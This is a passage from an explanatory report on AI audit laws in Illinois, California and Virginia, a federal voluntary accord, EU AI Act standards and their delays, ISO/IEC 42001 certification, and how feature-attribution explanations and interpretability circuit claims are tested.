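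Under AB 1405, a licensed accountant who follows the professional code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) automatically satisfies the law's rules on independence. The accountant also satisfies its rules on the contents of the report, provided the report addresses the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the state's accountancy board, which investigates. This treatment is understandable because accountancy already has examinations, discipline and rules on evidence. But an accountant's licence does not show that its holder can tell a well-designed test of a language model from a bad one. AB 1405 also requires registered auditors to assign staff with the necessary expertise, but accountants satisfy that requirement too by following their own profession's rules, which call for competence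 in more general terms.

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary mark of quality. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the same agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying suitable measures and methods. It also proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use, so two organisations could earn the same designation but use different tests.

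Before settling the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must consider existing standards and, where feasible, align its criteria with them. It also needs procedures for suspending a designation, for instance when an organisation hides a conflict of interest or has a cybersecurity lapse.

SB 813 began as a much stronger proposal. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes summaries of the earlier versions:

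- At first, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise.
- A later version replaced this with a state commission on AI standards and safety, which would have designated the verification organisations.
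- The commission then gained the task of developing standards for the assessments themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes two tiers in its analysis of the bill: minimum standards for meeting California law, and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it.
- The final law has no commission, no certification of models and no presumption of care. A court may treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive.

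The bill that reached the governor has the state decide who is a good auditor, but no longer requires it to write audit standards. Deciding who can audit was probably easier to agree on than the standards. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, accepts this modest scope, since his office describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements, and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". But Illinois's audit duty begins on the day of California's deadline for publishing its criteria for verification organisations, a year before California's register has to open. AB 1405 also seems to cover only audits under California's own laws, because applicants must list the California laws under which they work. Illinois developers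 could hire a firm that California has designated, but neither state's law requires them to.

### Virginia studies it and the White House asks for it

A Virginia bill, as first introduced, would have let verification organisations apply for a licence from the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), orders only a study, with a report due by 1 November 2026. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what standards developers already follow and what a framework for assessment by verification organisations would cost. It will consider the details of licensing only if it first recommends a framework. Virginia's approach is more cautious than Illinois's, which imposed the audit without settling whether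 anyone can measure the risks.

At the federal level, the main commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to put "robust internal controls" in place and work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether they function. A committee of the company's board then evaluates the reports of both internal and external auditors. The accord also raises the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time". Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of appointing about ten people to watch over it.

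Unlike the Illinois measure, this accord covers the controls themselves, so an auditor could in principle report that a company followed its own rules but the rules failed. However, a company that ignored the accord would face no fine. Rugaber and colleagues report that the auditor's findings would go to the board, but do not mention sharing them with the public.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Her criticism is still sound, because a company could call almost any outside consultant an "independent external auditor".

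She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and later reports favourably on them. The state laws deal with some conflicts of interest like this, but each has different gaps.

| Possible conflict | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment depends on the findings | Banned | No specific ban, but a general duty of independence | Banned |
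| Auditor and developer have a financial interest in each other | Banned in both directions, apart from fees | Banned if it would be expected to impair independence | The agency considers how the organisation manages conflicts |
| Auditor reviews work it did for the developer | No specific rule | Banned | No specific rule |
| Audit staff recently worked for the developer | No ban, but the report must disclose conflicts | Banned for 12 months if they had a material role in the matter under audit | No specific rule |
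| Auditor takes a job with the developer | No specific rule | Banned during the audit | No specific rule |

Desai's example would break California's rules from 2029, at least for covered audits, but Illinois does not expressly ban it. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars this only during the audit, so an auditor can join the developer immediately after finishing a favourable report.

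Financial auditing has a rule of thumb for how much of an audit firm's income may come from one client, but none of the three laws has an equivalent.

A federal law could still supersede state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would create federal oversight of frontier AI, and its full title includes "Independent Evaluation". Illinois has prepared for this by letting its agency designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's, but only if those rules require independent audits at least equivalent to the state's own. The accord would not seem to qualify, because its terms are voluntary.

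### How Europe turns a law into a standard

In the European Union, the technical detail is supposed to exist before companies have to comply. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most software for screening job applicants. Such a system must, for example, reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act gives no figure and leaves harmonised standards to explain how a developer can show that it has met the requirement.

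A harmonised standard goes through five steps:

1. The European Commission sends a formal request to the European standards bodies, listing the subjects and a deadline. For the AI Act, it sent one to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, covering ten subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. A technical committee drafts the text. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which can adopt an international standard if a suitable one exists or write a new one.
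3. In the enquiry, the national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, normally over 12 weeks. The drafters then work through the comments, which can take longer than the enquiry itself.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text. By this point they can accept or reject it but not rewrite it.
5. The Commission checks whether the standard really covers the legal requirements. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

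The presumption of compliance begins only when the Commission cites a standard, and it covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. If CEN and CENELEC have published a standard but the Commission has not cited it, a developer can follow it but must be ready to prove compliance another way. The Commission checks standards before citing them because private bodies write them, and a weak standard would in effect weaken the law.

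Under the AI Act, whether a standard exists can also affect who assesses a system. The vendor of a hiring model may assess its own compliance with or without a harmonised standard. For certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, a developer may assess its own compliance only if it has applied harmonised standards or a substitute from the Commission. Otherwise, it needs an assessment from an outside body that a national authority has approved. A late standard therefore means more third-party assessment of these systems, by bodies that have no agreed standard to assess against.

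### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by 30 April 2025, which would have given companies 15 months before most of the high-risk rules took effect on 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline, and the first draft to reach the enquiry stage, on quality management, did so only at the end of October 2025. That month the two bodies agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the most delayed standards, including the option of publishing a text straight after a successful enquiry without a formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, more than a year and a half late.

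Skipping the formal vote saves months, but it means national bodies can no longer reject a text after seeing how the drafters dealt with their comments. The ordinary procedure is slow partly because it gives objectors several chances to be heard.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the law's start should depend on when the standards were ready. The rules for listed uses such as hiring would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate standards or other support were available, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices would apply after 12 months. Even if the support never came, the two sets of rules would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose instead to make those two dates the fixed starting dates.

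| High-risk systems | Original date | Later date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission's version would have tied the start of the duty more closely to the standard. If the Commission had confirmed the support on 1 March 2027, for example, a hiring vendor would have had to comply from 1 September. But companies could not have known that date when they planned their budgets, and a dispute over whether the support was "adequate" could have delayed the law. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, the duty will apply before they are ready.

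Europe's delay means that the Act's requirements for hiring models will not protect job applicants until December 2027 at the earliest. Illinois will have a weaker law in force by then, covering different risks, and its auditors will have to work out much of what it means as they go. Neither approach produces a finished standard any sooner, but the European one puts most of the risk of delay on the affected public, while the Illinois one may produce early reports that are worth little.

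If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate, the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of compliance. This would be faster, but officials with less practical experience of building AI systems would write the text, rather than industry and national bodies.

### Certifying a company's management

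One international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is already in use, and companies often advertise that they meet it. It was published in December 2023 and sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation manages its work with AI.

To earn a certificate, the vendor of the hiring model would define which of its activities the system covers. It would assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, choose controls to address them, and keep records. It would audit itself regularly, have its managers review the results, and correct any problems. An outside certifier would check that these routines exist and that staff follow them.

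The certificate covers the company's management, not its models. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum score for accuracy or fairness, so the vendor could hold a valid certificate while its model missed 40% of the good nurses. The certifier would check that the company had considered such errors and decided what to do about them. This check is useful, especially for a product that changes every few weeks, because a sound routine can catch problems in versions that no auditor has seen. The certificate's scope also matters to a buyer, because a large company may have certified only one part of its business.

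For the same reason, conforming to ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish compliance with the AI Act. The standard lets an organisation manage risk in light of its own objectives, whereas the Act covers the risks a particular product poses to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 has therefore been writing a separate European standard on quality management.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, mainly on what their auditors need to know. A national accreditation body examines the certifier against both, and the certifier examines the vendor against ISO/IEC 42001. The hospital can check both the certifier's accreditation and the vendor's certification. If the certifier does careless work, the accreditation body can withdraw its accreditation.

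The Illinois law lacks this kind of structure, and SB 813 may build part of it. The structure cannot simply be copied, because every part of it depends on a written standard. An accreditation body can check whether a certifier's staff understand ISO/IEC 42001. It would have far more trouble checking whether someone is competent to audit a bioweapons threshold, for which no comparable document exists.

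Private schemes are trying to combine examinations of company controls with technical testing. Desai mentions a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over data, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes technical tests and quarterly retesting. Quarterly testing suits a changing product much better than an annual audit. But Desai acknowledges that a stronger method does not guarantee a credible result if the assessors lack expertise or independence.

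### Whether to wait for the standards

Business groups have mostly wanted the standards first. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association of software companies, warns against a separate California regime while national or international standards are unfinished. A company could have to redesign its audits for California and again when those standards arrive. At a hearing on AB 1405 in July 2025, the Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because auditors had no standards to follow, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the session.

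The final laws partly address these objections. The version of AB 1405 before that hearing would have started in 2027, but the one that passed starts in 2029. SB 813 requires the agency to reduce duplication by accepting audits that companies have already had done under similar requirements, if those audits satisfy California's. The agency must do this only "to the extent practicable", so companies cannot yet tell how much work it will save them.

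Supporters of early laws reply that requiring audits creates the auditing profession. Until companies have to buy audits, few people will train as AI auditors and few firms will pay to develop methods. Without practitioners, committees have little experience on which to base a standard, so waiting for one could mean waiting indefinitely. The European delays lend this some support, because committees struggled to write detailed rules for duties that nobody had yet carried out, even though the AI Act had set a date for companies well in advance. However, a tight deadline and a slow procedure could by themselves explain much of the delay.

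How much demand for audits a law creates depends on whom it covers. If ten companies qualified as large frontier developers in Illinois, there would be ten audits a year. At the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest level of assurance, the market would be worth $3 million to $6 million, which could support a few specialist teams but hardly a profession. (An Illinois audit is a different exercise and might cost more or less.) Rules for hiring tools could create far more work, since thousands of employers use them. But that work does not follow automatically, as most of the employers that researchers checked under New York's law had published no audit.

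Early demand for audits can also give cheap, lenient firms an advantage if developers choose their auditors and no standard separates thorough work from superficial work. Once established, these firms will have a say in any later standard and a strong incentive to oppose a demanding one. This seems a better argument for settling auditors' qualifications and independence early than for postponing audits. For example, AB 1405 could have applied rules against auditing one's own work well before 2029, because they do not depend on knowing how to measure a model's abilities.

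The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit assessors. This could spare Illinois, California and Virginia from each judging the same few firms, and would address part of the Business Software Alliance's complaint about separate regimes. The clearinghouse would still need criteria, which could at first cover what people already know how to check, such as conflicts of interest, security and record-keeping. It could add technical requirements as audits show which methods work. Illinois allows for such revisions, since its agency must report every year from 2029 and can recommend changes to the law.

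## How explanations of model decisions are tested

Auditors and regulators may want to check a company's explanation of a decision as well as the decision. If the vendor of the hiring model tells a rejected nurse that a gap in her employment counted against her, someone should be able to check whether that is true. Researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to test such explanations, but some of the most popular depend on choices that can reverse the result.

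Most of this work concerns feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output. An input can be a word in a résumé, a column in a table or a pixel in an image. For the nurse, an attribution might be −0.4 for the career gap, −0.1 for the distance to the hospital and +0.2 for her licence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main methods, which calculate these numbers in different ways:

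- Gradient methods measure how quickly the output changes when an input changes slightly.
- Integrated Gradients adds up such changes along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one.
- LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the results.
- SHAP uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. It averages how much an input adds to the output over all combinations of the other inputs.

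The basic obstacle to testing these explanations is that the correct attribution is usually unknown. Anyone who knew how the model weighed its inputs would not need the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who see a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong. For example, a heat map that highlighted the chest drain in an X-ray would look like a mistake, but it would be correct if the model had learned to spot drains.

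### Removing the important inputs

One way to test an explanation is to remove the inputs it rates as important and see how much the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change a lot. But most models cannot run with an input missing, so the tester has to put something in its place.

If a model computes f = 3a + 2b, then its output for a = 1 and b = 2 is 3 + 4 = 7. The importance of each input depends on the measure used.

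| Measure | a | b | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | a |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 3 | 4 | b |
| Drop in output when zero replaces the input | 3 | 4 | b |
| Drop in output when the average replaces the input (a = 0, b = 2) | 3 | 0 | a |

Suppose one explanation ranks b first and another ranks a first. A common test called Deletion removes inputs in the order an explanation ranks them, and gives a better score the faster the output falls. If zeros replace the removed inputs, removing b first takes the output from 7 to 3 to 0, while removing a first takes it from 7 to 4 to 0, so the explanation that ranks b first scores better. If averages replace them, removing b first leaves the output at 7 before it falls to 4, while removing a first takes it straight to 4, so the explanation that ranks a first scores better. Since the model, the case and the explanations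 are the same each time, a faithfulness score of this kind depends on the removal rule and means little if published without it.

Neither rule is wrong. If b stands for a nursing licence that every applicant holds, having the licence matters a great deal compared with not having it, but it is no reason to prefer this applicant to the others.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that the problem exists for linear models in general. When zeros replace the inputs, the methods with the best possible Deletion score include Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. When the tester adds uniform random noise, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The researchers also ran Deletion on a standard image classifier, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images.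 The ranking of the methods depended on whether the replacement was noise, a single colour, shuffled pixels or a distorted version of the picture. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable replacement.

Insertion, the reverse test, starts with a fully replaced image and puts the most important pixels back first. Its rankings were much more stable across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations. But 80% of its score came from images very unlike anything in the training data. The model's behaviour on such images may be a poor guide to how it handles normal ones, so the stable rankings could be consistently misleading.

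A good replacement removes the information in a region and leaves the image looking normal, but none of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both. With most of them, the model confidently recognised some object even when the image contained only the replacement. Picard and colleagues instead generate, for each model, an image that produces no activity in the layer just before the output. This improves the trade-off, but each model then has its own replacement, which would make scores harder to compare between models.

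Redundant inputs are a problem for deletion tests under any rule. If a résumé mentions intensive care experience twice, deleting one mention may not change the model's output, even though the model relies on that experience. Some researchers therefore delete the important inputs from the training data and retrain the model. The drop in accuracy shows whether those inputs carried information that the model could not find elsewhere, but the retrained model may work differently from the one in use.

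### Randomising the model

A simpler test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, which tests heat maps that show which pixels mattered. It replaces the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a useful explanation should change substantially.

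Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, a method that works on a late layer of the network, changed when the network was randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. Those two methods could not have helped anyone debug the model, because they would have produced much the same map for a broken one.

In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new models until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. The explanations for these models should again differ from those for a model trained on the correct labels, because the shuffled labels had no real connection to the images.

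The results for Integrated Gradients show why looking at heat maps is a poor test. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. But the map's rank correlation with the original, taking into account whether each pixel counted for or against the label, fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The researchers also showed that an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, produces images strikingly similar to some of these explanations.

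*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later reported that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random model, so it passed the test. A pass or fail therefore applies to a method only on the kind of data tested.

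Even a clear pass on a weight-randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation method is faithful, because a method that gave the right attributions with their signs reversed would also pass. The test is most useful for ruling out methods that fail it.

### Planting a known rule

Testers can also create a case in which they know the answer. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand so that each follows a known rule, such as a weighted sum or a logical "and". They then compared the attributions from seven methods or variants with those that the rule implies.

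On the weighted sum, almost every method was perfect. On a rule where some inputs cancel the effect of others, the mean squared error was 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, 0.175 for Integrated Gradients and 0.470 for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's error is surprising because it is also supposed to estimate Shapley values. Lee and colleagues attribute its poor results to the linear model it fits. Two programs that estimate the same quantity can therefore differ more in error than two methods with different aims.

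The tests also exposed a problem in Captum, a widely used code library. Its version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity with its activity on a reference input, had an average error of 62.9 on a rule where it should have had almost none. Captum applied a normalisation step at a different point from the one that DeepLIFT's creators recommend. With the recommended procedure, the error fell to zero. Researchers who had used Captum to compare DeepLIFT with other methods on models of this type could have blamed DeepLIFT for a fault in the code.

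Knowing the model's rule does not fully determine the correct explanation. For example, a model might recommend an interview only if an applicant has both a licence and experience. Removing either one changes the answer from yes to no, so each could be given all the credit. Shapley values have to add up to the total change, so they give each one half. Lee and colleagues calculated their expected attributions by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero, so the attributions they treat as correct depend partly on this method of removal.

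Results on hand-built networks may also fail to carry over to ordinary ones. When the researchers trained networks on data from the cancelling rule, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, perhaps because the trained networks spread the rule over many neurons. Scores differed even more between two versions of a small language model, both trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Removing words one at a time was the best of the five methods at crediting the trigger word on both versions, but it scored a perfect 1.000 on the version that gave the response more reliably and only 0.078 on the other.

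Many other tests use human judgement as the answer key, for instance by asking people to mark the part of a photograph that shows the object. This is riskier, because a model may not use the parts that people would. In one XAI-Units experiment, a network learned from pictures in which certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds. The attribution methods gave the shape only about half of the credit, compared with more than 90% for a network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds. If the correct answer had been defined as giving all the credit to the shape, the methods would have scored worse for revealing that the network had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

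### Asking people to use the explanation

Researchers have to give people a task to find out whether an explanation helps anyone, which none of these tests measures. The hospital could show recruiters 100 of the model's decisions, of which 20 are wrong, and ask them to correct the mistakes. Suppose recruiters without explanations correct eight mistakes and wrongly overrule five good decisions, which leaves 83 correct decisions. Recruiters with explanations correct 12 mistakes but overrule 15 good decisions, which leaves 77, a worse result even though they caught more mistakes.

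Researchers rarely test explanations with users. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ICML machine learning conference, examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. A language model answered 20 questions about each paper, and its answers matched the researchers' answers in 88% of a sample of 25. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users.

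Studies with users often measure preference instead of performance. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey with 148 responses. Participants looked at photographs of animals with up to six explanations of how a network had recognised each one, and chose up to two favourites without knowing which method had produced them. ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with typical examples, received 1,045 points, against 763 and 643 for two other methods. Its lead varied by animal, and another method scored highest for the bison. Participants tended to choose explanations that highlighted what they considered important, such as an elephant's trunk. These preferences are useful for designing a display, but an explanation that fits people's expectations may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

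Preparing the survey also showed why a standard for such studies should cover how heat maps are drawn. The programs drew theirs in very different styles, which confused people in a pilot, so the researchers had to redraw them all in the same style. Otherwise the drawing style might have affected the result.

Researchers can also show that an explanation is useful by using it to make a repair that others can measure. Stefanowski and his colleagues used heat maps to investigate a network that judged whether people in photographs were smiling. The maps highlighted neckties, and the network did tend to classify people who wore one as not smiling. Most of the correction methods they tried reduced the network's reliance on neckties and improved standard measures of fairness between groups. The improvement in fairness is evidence that the maps had identified a real problem. A survey of opinions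 about the maps could not have provided that evidence.

### When explanations disagree

Practitioners often explain the same decision with several methods and get different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of how often this happens and what practitioners do about it. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared less about the exact number given to each input than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision.

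The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the *k* most important inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k

One explanation of the nurse's rejection might list career gap, experience and distance, while another lists experience, career gap and licence. Two of the three inputs match, so the agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only matches in the same position, so here it is zero.

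One study applied six attribution methods to models trained on four datasets. Agreement between the methods varied widely. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they rated whole regions of the image, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they rated single pixels.

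On data about criminal defendants, the gradient methods split into two groups that disagreed with each other. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input. Picard and colleagues later found the same two groups to be optimal under different removal rules. In the worked example, the first group corresponds to the row that ranks a first because its weight is larger, and the second to the row that ranks b first because it contributes more to the total. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably due to the groups measuring different things, and more accurate calculation would not remove it.

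In a separate study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two differed. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7.0%. Common reasons were that a method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it, or that its explanation matched their intuition. Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 people (86%) who answered a question about resolving disagreements at work described personal rules of thumb or no method at all.

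Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting an attribution's assumptions, including the reference input and what it means for an input to be absent. SHAP, for example, can fill in a missing input independently of the others or use values that are realistic given the others. The two versions generally give different results when inputs are related, as age and years of experience are. With a checklist, readers could more easily tell a difference in assumptions from an error, but the nurse still would not know which explanation to believe.

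### Many metrics and few habits

Dembinsky and colleagues searched for every automatic metric proposed for testing explanations. They found 362 publications that introduced one or more, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Of these publications, 119 proposed comparing explanations with a dataset's supposed right answers, 75 proposed removing inputs in order of importance, and only five proposed randomising the model's weights. These figures count original proposals, so they don't show how often people use each test.

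Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score. A faithfulness score of 0.6 can show that one explanation did better than another under the same conditions, but not that it is good enough to give to a rejected applicant. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing scores with those of a random explanation and using several metrics with different settings. They also found that only two of the 41 groups had been used for explanations written in ordinary language, the form an applicant would most likely receive.

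People who use explanations at work seem to pay little attention to these metrics. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, but its users named 16 techniques.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% |
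| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Used quantitative metrics to evaluate explanations | 35.3% |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |

About three quarters of respondents still found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful. The survey is small, and people who had good experiences may have been more willing to answer it. The respondents' satisfaction is also hard to interpret because so many of them could not tell a good explanation from a bad one.

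### What toolkits fix

Shared software removes some of the variation by giving everyone the same code. The toolkits differ in how much of the test they supply.

| Toolkit | What it supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantus | More than 30 metrics | The data, the model and the choice of metric |
| OpenXAI | Real and synthetic datasets, trained models, methods and metrics | Whether a trained model really follows the rule behind the synthetic data |
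| XAI-Units | Synthetic data, hand-built models and expected attributions | Whether the results apply to models in real use |
| ExplainBench | Three real datasets on crime, income and lending, three explanation methods and three types of metric | Which metric matters for a given user |

Two teams using Quantus could get results that can't be compared if one replaced missing inputs with zeros and the other with averages. OpenXAI comes closer to a full protocol because it also standardises the data and models. But the correct attributions in its synthetic data hold only for the most accurate possible model, and a real model may have learned something else. A fault in shared code can also affect everyone who uses it, as the DeepLIFT example shows.

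### What the formal standards specify

The formal documents mostly help people choose and describe explanations, and offer much less help with testing them. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a specification on explainability published in September 2025, describes methods and gives guidance on which of them suit the aims of different groups, including developers, auditors, regulators and the people affected by a system's decisions. According to its table of contents, it has about 25 pages on methods and about two on evaluating a system's explainability. An annex covers risks such as confirmation bias and explanations that are too persuasive.

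The March 2025 ISO/IEC draft defines two properties that a tester could measure. "Behavioural accuracy" is how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. "Simulatability" is how well people can apply the given criteria in their heads to arrive at the output. Neither guarantees faithfulness. If every applicant with a career gap also lacked intensive care experience, an explanation based on experience could predict all the rejections even though the model used only the gap.

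IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, approved its *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in February 2024 and is working on a stricter document on the same subject. The guide covers requirements in different situations, types of method, and ways to measure a system's accuracy, privacy and security (IEEE, 2024).

The stricter document, IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), would come closer to a pass-or-fail test. It is meant to set mandatory and optional requirements for a system to count as explainable, and to define partial and full explainability separately. When IEEE (2021) authorised the project, the working group expected to submit a text for final review in July 2024. IEEE approved a new authorisation in November 2025, and the standard is still in development.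 For now, a hospital that wanted to require an "explainable" hiring model would have to write its own test into the contract.

### One test suite or several

Afful (2025) argues for a common test suite in *ExplainBench*. Researchers currently design their own tests, so readers cannot compare methods across papers or easily repeat the results. If everyone used the same data, models and metrics, a new method would have to beat the old ones under conditions its inventors had not chosen. Dembinsky and colleagues also want a more standardised suite, but think researchers first need to find out when the existing metrics agree and what thresholds make sense.

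Moshkovitz and colleagues do not advocate "a single universal benchmark", because users, tasks and criteria for success differ too much. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know exactly what the model used, even if the answer is complicated. The rejected nurse may want a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change that would have led to a different decision. "You would have been invited if you were ten years younger" could be faithful to the model without helping her get the job, though it might help her lawyer argue age discrimination. A test suite that gave this explanation a single score would hide the difference between how faithful it is and how useful it is for each purpose.

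A common suite would also encourage developers to optimise for it. Many counterfactual methods already optimise for the properties on which researchers later score them, such as changing as few inputs as possible. Stefanowski notes that these properties often conflict and that no single method is best. His group generates counterfactuals with several methods and discards any counterfactual that another matches or beats on every criterion. If several remain, a person can look at them all, or a program can pick the one closest to an ideal score on all criteria.

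The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because some faults make an explanation useless to everybody, including both the engineer and the nurse. An attribution program has such a fault if its output barely changes when the model's weights are made random, or if it fails on a simple weighted sum. A common suite could check for these faults and report removal scores under several fixed replacement rules, so that nobody could choose the most flattering one. Explanations in ordinary language and other kinds of evidence, such as claims about features inside a network, would need new versions of the suite with their own tests.

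Usefulness would still need separate tests for each purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest making these tests cheaper by checking whether an automatic metric predicts how well people do a particular task. If recruiters consistently made better decisions when explanations had higher faithfulness scores, the hospital could rely on the score for routine checks and repeat the study with recruiters only occasionally. It would need a different study before using the score to judge the letters it sends to applicants.

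## How claims about a model's internal workings are tested

Feature attribution shows which words in a résumé affected a decision, but not how the model used them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that computation. They mostly claim either that a small set of components, called a circuit, carries out a task, or that a direction in the model's activations represents a concept, such as a career break.

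Researchers test claims about a model's internal workings by changing something inside the model and watching the output. If a direction in a hiring model's activations really represents career breaks, removing it should change some answers for applicants who have had one and leave the answers for other applicants unchanged. Removing a random direction should change hardly any answers.

### Scoring a circuit

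In one of the field's most studied tasks, a model has to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A proposed circuit for this task consists of some of the network's components and the connections between them. Researchers test the circuit by removing everything else from the network.

Removing a component means replacing its activations with others. Researchers often run the model on an altered sentence, in which Mary gives the apple and the right answer is "John", and copy the activations from that run into the components outside the circuit. This technique is called activation patching.

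The circuit score, usually called faithfulness, is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else replaced, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit at all.

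A hypothetical model has only two components. Component A tracks who is giving the apple, so it adds 3 to m for the original sentence and subtracts 3 for the altered one. Component B adds 1 for both sentences because the model is slightly biased towards the name Mary. For the original sentence, m(M) = 3 + 1 = 4.

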